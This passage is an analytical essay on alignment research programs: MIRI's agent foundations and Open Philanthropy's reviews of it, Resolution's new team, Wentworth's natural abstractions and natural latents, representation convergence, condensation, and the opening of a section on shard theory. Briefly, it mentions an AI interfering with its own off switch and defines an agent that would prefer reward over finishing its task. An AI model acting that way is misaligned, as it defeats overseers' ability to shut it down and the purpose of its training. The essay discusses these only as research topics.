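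In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress on these projects, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares judged that the work had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He couldn't tell whether the cause was their poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

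Better researchers might succeed if the problem was execution, as might a longer attempt if the subject is just hard. Only a flaw in the theory would count against what Lakatos called the hard core. MIRI published so little of the work that outsiders can neither help identify the right explanation nor learn much from the failure.

Soares also argued that if AI systems with general human-level abilities may arrive soon, researchers whose work is going too slowly should switch to work that could still affect the first such systems. This argument doesn't depend on the theory being wrong, and Soares still had some hope for the theory.

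This failure shouldn't count against logical induction or the later published theory, which had different aims, but it does count somewhat against the judgment of MIRI's leaders, who had chosen these projects as the most promising.

### From MIRI to Resolution

MIRI later stopped supporting its public theoretical work because of the same argument about timing. It announced in 2024 that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June, because Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such research would produce significant results in time. Managers considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it continue as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. They praised the team's past work and didn't claim that its results were wrong.

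In 2026 part of the team reunited at Resolution, a new nonprofit originally called Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment. Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, and admits that all of them could fail. It wants reasons to expect that a system will be safe before anyone trains it, and hopes to find them faster by automating research. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports support from a large philanthropic funder, but the grant is to the whole organization, so it doesn't show how much confidence the funder has in agent foundations.

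In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen names five members: himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are studying what concepts are (building on a theory called condensation) and when one agent should trust another or regard it as legitimate. They are also working on better foundations for game theory.

Gillen acknowledges that this work is unlikely to be very useful if someone builds superintelligence soon, and he considers efforts to delay it generally more important than technical safety research. The team joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up its work, though he is unsure how much it will help. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that they thought nobody could safely delegate to machines. Using AI to find proofs that people can check is much safer than delegating the whole problem,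 but it may not help with the slowest part. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and researchers still lack the right definitions for most of the 2014 problems.

### One subject or several?

MIRI's researchers started with proofs about self-trust, moved on to markets in mathematical sentences, and then to frames, factors and concepts. A skeptic could describe this history as drift, but Garrabrant defended a different reading in an online exchange with Wentworth. He divided the work into an era led by Yudkowsky (2001–2013), one he named after Benya Fallenstein (2014–2016), and one he named after himself, which began in 2017. Although the people changed almost completely from one era to the next, he thought all three groups, and Wentworth too, were aiming at roughly the same thing, a general theory of agency. He thought this happened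 because agency is a natural subject that people keep arriving at, not because each group had learned it from the last.

He agreed that the emphasis had moved from agents that reason about themselves to agents that are part of their world, and then to abstraction, but he saw these as connected. Wentworth accepted that some vision of a general theory had been there all along, but objected that developing it had not been MIRI's main goal for most of its history. Yudkowsky's early essays, for instance, were mostly about how people could think better.

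The 2014 list gives Garrabrant some support. The new team's projects on concepts, trust and game theory correspond fairly well to ontology identification, Vingean reflection and decision theory. But "agency" is broad enough to cover almost any change of topic. The case would be stronger if later results depended on earlier ones, but only some do. Kusum builds on the reflective oracles of 2015, and factored space models rework Garrabrant's earlier theory of finite factored sets. However, the central theorem about factored space models does not use logical induction, and neither theory has yet solved the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

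Garrabrant acknowledged that if the three groups had the same target, as he believed, each group's lack of progress is evidence about how hard that target is. He told Wentworth to take MIRI's slow progress at least as seriously as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's exact problem for half as long. He didn't think this should discourage Wentworth much, because MIRI had averaged only about four public researchers in agent foundations over the previous decade. On the skeptic's reading, each problem received even less attention, so the open ones may simply be neglected.

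Agent foundations produced logical induction in 2016 and the theorem about factored spaces in 2024, so "drift" is too harsh a word for it. But only logical induction largely solved a problem as the agenda had stated it. Since then the researchers have kept roughly the same subject but changed their questions about it, and they have not published a running account of which 2014 problems they consider solved, replaced or abandoned.

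## Could outside experts judge agent foundations?

In 2016, a funder who wanted to know whether agent foundations was making progress had almost no one to ask except the people doing it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried to get an independent assessment of how much solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would reduce the risks from advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them.

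MIRI chose five recent papers or results that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy, the funder, had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more new researchers. This also helped to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

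The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered. At the end, the advisors and staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other research they might fund. They found most of the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and the advisors thought a supervised student would do much better.

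Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The staff thought they could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. They made a grant partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work, and because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisors. They also wanted to support unusual approaches and to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

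### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI's director, Nate Soares, to predict them. He estimated how likely each paper was to get a "good", "meh" or "bad" response, and published the forecasts afterward in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Subject | Forecast for outside reviewers (good / meh / bad) | What happened |
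|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | A proof checker that reasons about its own logic | 10% / 65% / 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Estimating answers that take too long to compute | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical links between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
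| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning to predict computations whose results arrive later and later | 8% / 57% / 35% | Neither reviewer thought it significant |

MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its researchers. If that was true, the disappointing reviews are weak evidence. To calculate how weak, we can use the same rule we applied to Dawid's failed search for alternatives. We multiply the starting odds of progress by the chance of an unimpressed review if MIRI was making progress, divided by the chance of one if it was not.

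Soares believed that MIRI was making progress, but he still gave "Inductive Coherence" an 80 percent chance of a "meh" or "bad" response. If we use 80 percent as the chance of an unimpressed review when research is progressing, such a review is at least 0.8 times as likely with progress as without it, because the chance without progress cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who began by thinking progress as likely as not should then still give it at least a 44 percent chance after one unimpressed review. For the paper on delays, the minimum is 48 percent.

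Two bad reviews of each paper could lower the same person's estimate further, to as little as 35 percent, but only if the reviewers judged independently. If the same unfamiliar style put them all off, the later reviews would add little evidence to the first.

The forecast also makes praise more informative. Suppose good work has a 20 percent chance of impressing a reviewer and poor work has a 5 percent chance. One favorable review then quadruples the odds of progress, while one unfavorable review lowers them only slightly.

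None of this counts in MIRI's favor, because a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same forecast and been right. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, offered a similar defense based on Kuhn. She argued that in a field without a paradigm, even good work can at most interest many readers who disagree about its value, but a lot of bad work gets the same reception. Still, warning a funder about the reviewers beforehand is better than complaining about them afterward, and because the warning included numbers, others could check it.

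One of the forecasts did badly. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but a reviewer found several problems in the proofs. The reviewer could not establish that the main theorem was valid, though they suspected that the proof could be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

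### What the reviewers caught and missed

Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviews are much more informative than the overall verdict. One professor strongly suspected that no program could tell how close the estimates in "Inductive Coherence" were to their final values. Later that year, Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar limit for logical induction. The professor had identified one of the main obstacles to using logical induction without having seen it.

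The reviewers also gave MIRI credit for technical skill while judging relevance to safety separately. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

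The reviewers agreed much less about difficulty. One reviewer of the paper on delays thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Both estimates imply that the result was fairly easy, but they differ so much that we shouldn't put much weight on the comparison with a graduate student's output.

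The biggest problem was that Open Philanthropy had asked for reviews of separate papers. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical links between mathematical statements, and the paper on delays gave a way to learn from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. The obvious methods for doing these two things were incompatible, which is what interested MIRI. According to Soares, attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. He had told Open Philanthropy before the reviews that he considered the two papers a single result.

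After listing reasons to doubt "Inductive Coherence", one advisor wrote that the conflict between MIRI's two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might lead to something better. That was a good guess, but nothing in the review form let it affect the verdict much.

The choice of papers also mattered. MIRI had offered a paper on reflective oracles as well, and Soares gave it at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outside reviewers, higher than he gave any of the four in the table. Open Philanthropy left the paper out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. Other researchers have since built on reflective oracles, so the review probably missed some of MIRI's most useful work.

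### Was the assessment unfair?

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who donated to MIRI that year, thought the assessment of its progress was "quite unfair". He argued that MIRI had done important work in stating problems precisely, and that the solutions were sometimes easy once this was done. He also thought a student can make progress much faster by filling in the details of an established field than by laying the foundations of a new one. In his view, MIRI's output was plausibly comparable to that of some of Oxford's most talented mathematics doctoral students.

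Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about the theory and not just the difficulty of the theorems. One, for instance, had asked why the properties defined in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones for a reasoner with limited time, and complained that MIRI didn't seem to be thinking about this. Cotton-Barratt conceded the point and concluded that he and Open Philanthropy mainly disagreed about what to infer when researchers fail to explain the value of their work. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had once failed for over a year to convince him that decision theory mattered for safety, and then succeeded.

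Yudkowsky had a more radical objection to judging the work by its difficulty. In an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the reviews, he wrote that any technique simple enough to use in a real AI system would look obvious in hindsight. He took hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He thought progress mostly meant getting people to recognize open problems, such as how to build an AI with no reason to interfere with its own off switch.

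If he was right, the reviewers' favorite paper was a poor guide to MIRI's progress. His view suggests judging progress instead by whether outsiders start working on the problems MIRI has posed. By 2017, researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had published papers on corrigibility, which includes the off-switch problem. Logical uncertainty and self-trust had attracted much less interest.

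### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the core of agent foundations, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He estimated that if this theory matured and people did little other alignment research, there was about a 20 percent chance it would significantly help researchers build aligned AI when advanced systems first became possible. He lowered this to about 10 percent after accounting for the other research people would do.

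His 20 percent reflected his doubt that the theory would fit real machines. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning derived from principles, and Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. His main example was AIXI, an ideal agent based on Solomonoff's predictor. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he thought inspiration was much less than MIRI was promising. Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better showed how basic theory can help engineers.

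Low support among AI researchers also influenced Dewey, though he knew it could be misleading. A few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously had persuaded him that it was a significant advance, yet it had won little support among professional philosophers, which he blamed on poor communication and social dynamics. But he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied the rest of the agenda and become enthusiastic about it.

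The reduction to 10 percent came from Christiano's proposed alternative, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano argued that the system would not need a perfect model of human preferences. With even a rough one, it could recognize that people do not want it to kill them and that it should ask when unsure, and it could improve from there. Dewey thought that if something like this worked, agent foundations would have little left to contribute.

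A commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find faults in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticize because they were concrete enough to write as code. The commenter also complained that all four advisors had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it. This is a reasonable worry, and Christiano was helping to judge a rival of his own approach. But he was MIRI's strongest supporter among the advisors, so it is hard to argue that his interests explain the verdict.

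Dewey rightly didn't treat a 10 percent chance of significant help as a reason to abandon the program. Few other funders were likely to pay for the work, so he wanted to support enough of it to find out whether it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the grant it had decided against in 2016. It made the grant mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by someone who was interested in AI safety and whom the machine learning community generally considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with those qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by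 then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, based on the balance of its advisors' opinions, that the research was valuable. But it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In Laudan's terms, it had decided that agent foundations was worth pursuing without accepting its claims. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) added that the increase in funding depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

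If experts rarely like this sort of work even when it is good, it was reasonable to take one enthusiastic expert seriously. But a funder who consults enough people will probably find an enthusiast even if the work is poor. Outsiders couldn't check the reviewer's arguments because Open Philanthropy did not have permission to publish them or name the reviewer. One critic complained that Open Philanthropy should have used a panel for such a large grant. Another had bet $1,000 at even odds that its next evaluation of MIRI would be no more favorable than the first. He conceded the bet, and the money went to MIRI.

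The review also covered only one published result, while the grant supported everything MIRI did. MIRI spent much of the following years on the private projects that it acknowledged in 2020 had failed. The enthusiastic review was evidence about those projects only as a sign of the researchers' ability.

Later grants depended even less on technical review. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced another $2.65 million over two years. The funder's view of the arguments for and against had changed little, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7.7 million in 2020. The growing grants were not a sign of growing scientific success.

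### The twenty-year forecast

The 2016 advisors also made a forecast that we can now partly check. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if developers used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, and their developers do not appear to use logical induction or reflective oracles to make them safer. MIRI stopped supporting the work in 2024 because of timing.

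So far the advisors look right. They may have been better at this question than at judging MIRI's progress because this question depended partly on where machine learning, their own field, was going. Dewey's preferred alternative has also done well in one respect, since developers now routinely train language models on human demonstrations and ratings. Researchers still disagree about whether such training will keep working for systems far more capable than people.

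Soares had traced most of his disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs. He thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first, but later events count against this. He also thought it would be very hard to align an AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons. No one has yet aligned such a system, with or without that understanding, so this second belief has not been disproved.

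Outside experts can therefore tell a funder a good deal about a program like agent foundations. They can find gaps in proofs, recognize unusual skill and judge whether the work fits the technology that engineers are likely to use. They are much less reliable at judging whether a new definition is the right one, because that depends on what later researchers can do with it. In early 2016, even Soares thought the two papers behind logical induction were unremarkable on their own. A funder would learn more by asking the same experts to review a whole line of work, and to review it again a few years later.

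## Has the natural abstractions program moved from theorems to tests?

Agent foundations lacks a running account of its work, but Wentworth has kept something close to one for natural abstractions. Toward the end of each year from 2021 to 2025, he posted what he expected to do next and, from 2022 on, how his earlier expectations had turned out. His central hypothesis is empirical, and he set out to test it.

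### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have small summaries of what matters far away from them, people use these summaries as concepts, and a wide variety of other minds would too.

In their 2023 review of the program, Chan, Lang and Jenner separated an empirical claim from a mathematical one. The empirical claim is that most systems that learn about the world, including people and neural networks, draw on the same fairly distinct set of concepts. The mathematical claim is that these concepts depend only on redundant information, which we can recover from many parts of a system. For example, we can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but we can work out how one of its atoms is vibrating only from the patch around that atom.

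Redundancy can't fully explain which concepts minds form. We can recover both the gear's speed and its temperature from any patch, and therefore the product of the two, but nobody has a concept for that product. The hypothesis also has to explain why minds settle on speed and temperature separately.

Soares used a box of gas to argue for shared concepts, in a passage that Wentworth quotes in *The Plan* (2023). Suppose you want to predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time from now. Any small error about the starting conditions grows with each collision, until only conserved quantities such as the total energy are useful. Only an omniscient being could still predict the particle exactly, so a superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements would have to rely on the same few quantities as a human physicist.

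The argument is convincing for gases, but it isn't obvious how a conservation law would lead to concepts like trees and cars. One reader of the 2023 review also pointed out that a claim about "most" minds is hard to refute, because any mind that lacks a concept can be called an exception. A theory could help with both problems if it specified which concepts to expect in which minds.

### What the reviewers found missing

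An early result of the program was the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original message and Xₜ what player t hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so the information that Xₜ carries about X₀ can never increase as t grows. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough down the line, the players pass on the surviving information almost perfectly. In a gas, the surviving information would be the energy and other conserved quantities.

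Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out the first full proof, about a year and a half after Wentworth had sketched one. Wentworth had described the core theory of natural abstractions as about 80 percent finished. They disagreed, and listed several gaps:

- The theorem is about what happens at infinite distance, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters across a room and is irrelevant in another galaxy.
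- Wentworth had claimed that the surviving information is small enough for a simple summary. The theorem doesn't show this.
- Two minds can hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. A well-encrypted message contains everything in the original, but that is no help to someone who can't decrypt it.
- The answer depends on how we divide up the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions then share a piece of information, namely which side they are on. If we describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, that redundancy can disappear.

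They also worried about the lack of experiments. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had been optimistic about running some soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. They thought researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on the empirical question without his theory.

Wentworth conceded most of this. He was already working on how minds represent concepts, he had found finite distances harder than expected, and he admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" about simple summaries. He disputed the point about dividing up a system, arguing that physical influences are local, which strongly favors one way of dividing the world into pieces. One reviewer replied that the center of mass is also a reasonable description, although it mixes information from distant places.

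On experiments, he answered that he was trying to find the right ideas quickly, not to produce results he could defend to critics. He said he ran experiments when he thought they would teach him something, and that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though outsiders couldn't necessarily assess that evidence. This is a decent reason for him to pursue the program, but it gives other people very little reason to accept its claims.

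### Natural latents

By the end of 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had a theory that works at finite distances. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents it as a translation problem. Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment, and they make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses.

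Two quantities from information theory make this precise. H(Y | X) is the average number of bits we still need to specify Y after learning X. I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still provide about each other once we know Λ. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is small, so that Λ explains nearly all of the connection between them. A variable Y is redundant if H(Y | X₁) and H(Y | X₂) are both small, so that we can nearly recover Y from either one alone. A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is an example for two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium, because we can determine it from either portion and, once we know it, examining one portion gives us no more information about the other.

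The main result is that a mediator nearly determines anything redundant:

H(Y | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Y | X₁) + H(Y | X₂)

We can derive this in three steps:

1. Split what we don't know about Y, given Λ, into the part that X₁ would reveal and the part that it would not: H(Y | Λ) = I(Y; X₁ | Λ) + H(Y | X₁, Λ). The last term is at most H(Y | X₁), because learning Λ as well cannot make us less certain on average.
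2. Y and X₂ together reveal at least as much about X₁ as Y does alone. So I(Y; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Y; X₁ | X₂, Λ).
3. X₁ cannot reveal more about Y than we still don't know. So I(Y; X₁ | X₂, Λ) ≤ H(Y | X₂, Λ) ≤ H(Y | X₂).

Combining the three gives the inequality. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ are connected only through Λ, so anything they both contain must also be in Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant and can serve as Y. Bob's latent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it can serve as Λ. Every term on the right-hand side is then small, so Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, Alice's also nearly determines Bob's, and translation works in both directions.

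Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can get her guarantee only if her latent is redundant. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about X₁. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either one alone, which is what redundancy means.

Suppose X₁ consists of two coin flips, S and A, and X₂ consists of S and a third flip, B, so the two variables share exactly one bit, S. If Alice uses S as her latent and Bob uses the whole of X₁, all three terms in the inequality are zero. Bob can read S directly from his latent, so Alice's concept translates perfectly into his. His doesn't translate into hers, because she can't recover A from S. If Bob instead used only A, his latent would explain none of what X₁ and X₂ share. The first term would then be one bit, so the inequality would no longer guarantee that he could recover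 any of S, and in fact he couldn't.

The result also holds approximately with some noise. If X₂ contains a copy of S that is wrong 1 percent of the time, S is still a natural latent to a good approximation, and a perfect mediator lacks at most 0.08 bits of the information in S. If the copy is wrong 20 percent of the time, that limit rises to 0.72 bits out of one, which makes the guarantee weak. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many systems have no natural latent, even approximately.

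This answers the reviewers' objection about infinite distance in the way Lakatos recommended, by making the size of the errors part of the theorem rather than excluding the awkward cases. The theorem addresses the objection about dividing up a system by explicitly assuming that Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. The encryption objection still applies, because Bob's latent might determine Alice's in a way that nobody could feasibly compute.

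It is also unclear how far the theory extends beyond physical properties. A reader of the 2023 review asked where the concept "three" is in a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor, since no single object reveals it. Wentworth considered the concepts of pure mathematics the biggest omission from the new framework, and hoped category theorists would deal with them.

### Five years of The Plan

In *The Plan* (2021), the first of his annual posts, Wentworth hoped to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He put abstraction first because he thought so many other problems depended on it. By *The Plan* (2022), he was less committed to human values as the target and wanted to find out which targets an AI's own concepts could express. The table compares some of his forecasts from 2021 to 2023 with what happened.

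| Year | What Wentworth expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | In 2022 he reported that this "basically didn't happen" |
| 2021 | A shared paradigm for alignment in about five years | In 2022 he thought it was coming early; in 2024 he had largely given up hope of it |
| 2021 | A better than even chance that the plan would work in time | In 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent |
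| 2021 (published in 2022) | About three years to settle the core concepts of agent foundations, and five more to put them into practice | At the end of 2025 he and Lorell were still looking for the next major concept |
| 2022 | A paper proving what mathematical form natural abstractions take, and algorithms based on it | By March 2023 he had told the reviewers that the proof was wrong |
| 2023 | A simple product, if experiments with an image generator succeeded | The attempt failed in early 2024 |

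Most of these forecasts were too optimistic, but we know that mainly because Wentworth wrote them down and then reported on them. The proof is the most worrying case. In 2022 he called it satisfying and said he had a new idea for using it every week or two. A few months later he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the statement it was supposed to prove was false. If he had published the proof before building on it, somebody might have found the mistake sooner.

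Outsiders have learned even less from his experiments than from his theorems. In 2022 he reported that he and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. He also said a related method had worked "quite well" on a neural network that generates images. He had not written up either experiment.

The most ambitious attempt began in late 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell started a three-to-four-month project to build an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image generator. If natural latents match human concepts, users should be able to directly edit the things they care about, such as by moving one person's head. To save time, Wentworth and Lorell tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. According to *The Plan* (2024), the editor did not work very well, and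 they learned almost nothing from the failure. They now consider the project a major mistake.

This shouldn't count as a refutation, because the shortcuts may have been at fault. Success would also have been weak evidence, since an image editor can be popular for reasons unrelated to natural latents. Wentworth's prediction about bacteria was a better test because it described a measurement that could contradict it.

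In the comments on the 2024 post, Wentworth explained that the earlier success had been on a small network trained on handwritten digits, and that the image editor had worked about as well. He called the first a success and the second a failure because he had raised his standard in between. The higher standard makes sense for a product, but neither experiment had a threshold that outsiders knew beforehand.

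Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid mechanics. They hoped to build a simulator that could automatically select which summaries of a fluid to track, but the project produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator. *The Plan* (2025) reports no result for it and describes their search for the theory's next major piece. They don't yet know how minds represent natural abstractions, what laws connect high-level variables such as pressure and temperature, or how to reconstruct the details of a system from its summary. They understand even less about how a trained network stores what it has learned about its environment.

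In 2022 Wentworth noted that theory was going faster than he expected and practice slower, a possible sign that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality. He wasn't too worried because the gap was small, but three years later it is much larger. The program has stayed on one subject and solved the problem of approximation, so it isn't drifting. But it is hardly closer to an abstraction thermometer than it was in 2021.

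One reader of the 2025 update made a similar complaint. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would need to work three to four times faster to be roughly on track, and the reader couldn't see progress consistent with that estimate. The reader thought they were jumping from a few examples to a completely general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon warned against, and wanted them to study particular concepts in detail first. The reader had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, but the 2025 update contains no new estimate of how far Wentworth and Lorell are from being on track, which would have been the most direct answer.

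A second reader went further, guessing that at least 10,000 people have contributed as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first reader strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth's philosophical writing on alignment above nearly everyone else's.

### Are neural networks converging anyway?

The empirical half of the hypothesis could be right even if the theoretical work makes no progress. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and his colleagues tested this by comparing which items different networks represent as similar. For example, an image model might place a photograph of a lighthouse close to certain other photographs. If a language model places the lighthouse photograph's caption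 close to the captions of those same photographs, the two models' representations match in that case.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better agree more with image models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the two models have the same neighbors for every item. The researchers left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Later results have been mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the internal codes of different text models without matched examples, which is fairly close to what Alice and Bob need. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although the models still agreed about which items are close neighbors.

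Chan, Lang and Jenner had already found conflicting evidence in older research. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but some features appear in one network and not in another. Copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalize differently on new tasks. In one study, small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups developed different representations even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

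Wentworth predicted convergence before Huh and colleagues published, so he deserves some credit. But since at least 2014 other researchers had been asking whether networks learn the same features, so by Lakatos's original standard the prediction was hardly novel. The networks also learned largely from material that people had written, photographed or selected. They may have converged partly because they all learned human concepts, and that would be little evidence about minds with a different history.

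None of these comparisons tests the program's distinctive claim, which is that networks share concepts because those concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work of Huh and colleagues as a reason to want a theory of convergence, so they can't also count it as confirmation of the theory they built.

A proper test would start with a simulated system whose natural latents researchers can calculate. They would train several different networks on it and check whether all the networks represent those latents, and whether the networks agree less about other variables that are equally useful for prediction. If they agreed just as often about the other variables, natural latents would not explain the convergence. Wentworth and Lorell propose part of this in their 2025 update: training networks of various designs on physical data and looking for what they have in common. They think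 this could reveal what natural abstractions are, so they see it more as a way to develop the theory than to test it.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, now on the agent foundations team at Resolution, has developed a related theory called condensation. In *Condensation* (2025), his colleague Abram Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about encoding everything in a message efficiently. According to Demski's *Condensation and Relevance*, compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate droplets so that someone can answer a typical question by looking at only a few of them.

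The coin flips from earlier show the difference. Suppose S, A and B are stored in notebooks, and a reader will later need either X₁ (S and A) or X₂ (S and B). A single compressed notebook takes only three bits, but the reader has to read all of it in either case. With separate notebooks for X₁ and X₂, the reader reads only two bits, but S is stored twice. The best arrangement is to give S, A and B a notebook each, so that nothing is repeated and the reader opens only two notebooks. The notebook used in both cases contains S, the natural latent.

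Condensation can also handle cases that natural latents leave out. If only two of three variables share a bit, that bit is not redundant across all three, so no natural latent for the whole set can include it. A condensation can still give it its own notebook. This may suit human concepts better, because most of them are relevant to only some questions.

Eisenstat and Wentworth have arrived at such similar ideas that it is encouraging, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never heard of each other's work, because they belong to the same small research community. Wentworth has read too much into such agreement before. In 2022 he saw a sign that a paradigm was forming in the fact that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem. Two years later he had largely stopped expecting one.

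## What happened to shard theory's predictions?

Wentworth's experiments had no standard of success that outsiders knew beforehand. In early 2023, Turner's shard theory team came closer to having one. Before publishing its findings on a small maze-solving network, the team posted questions about the findings and invited readers to forecast the answers.

Turner and Pope had started with people, assuming that the human cortex begins nearly blank, that it learns to predict what a person will perceive, and that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley center where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who enjoys seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and gradually creates a friendship shard that is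 active in similar situations.

They expect much the same from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make actions that led to reward more likely. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this process shapes a network without normally making reward its goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing its task over finishing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza would have to prefer the reward signal to the pizza.

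### What the theory rules out

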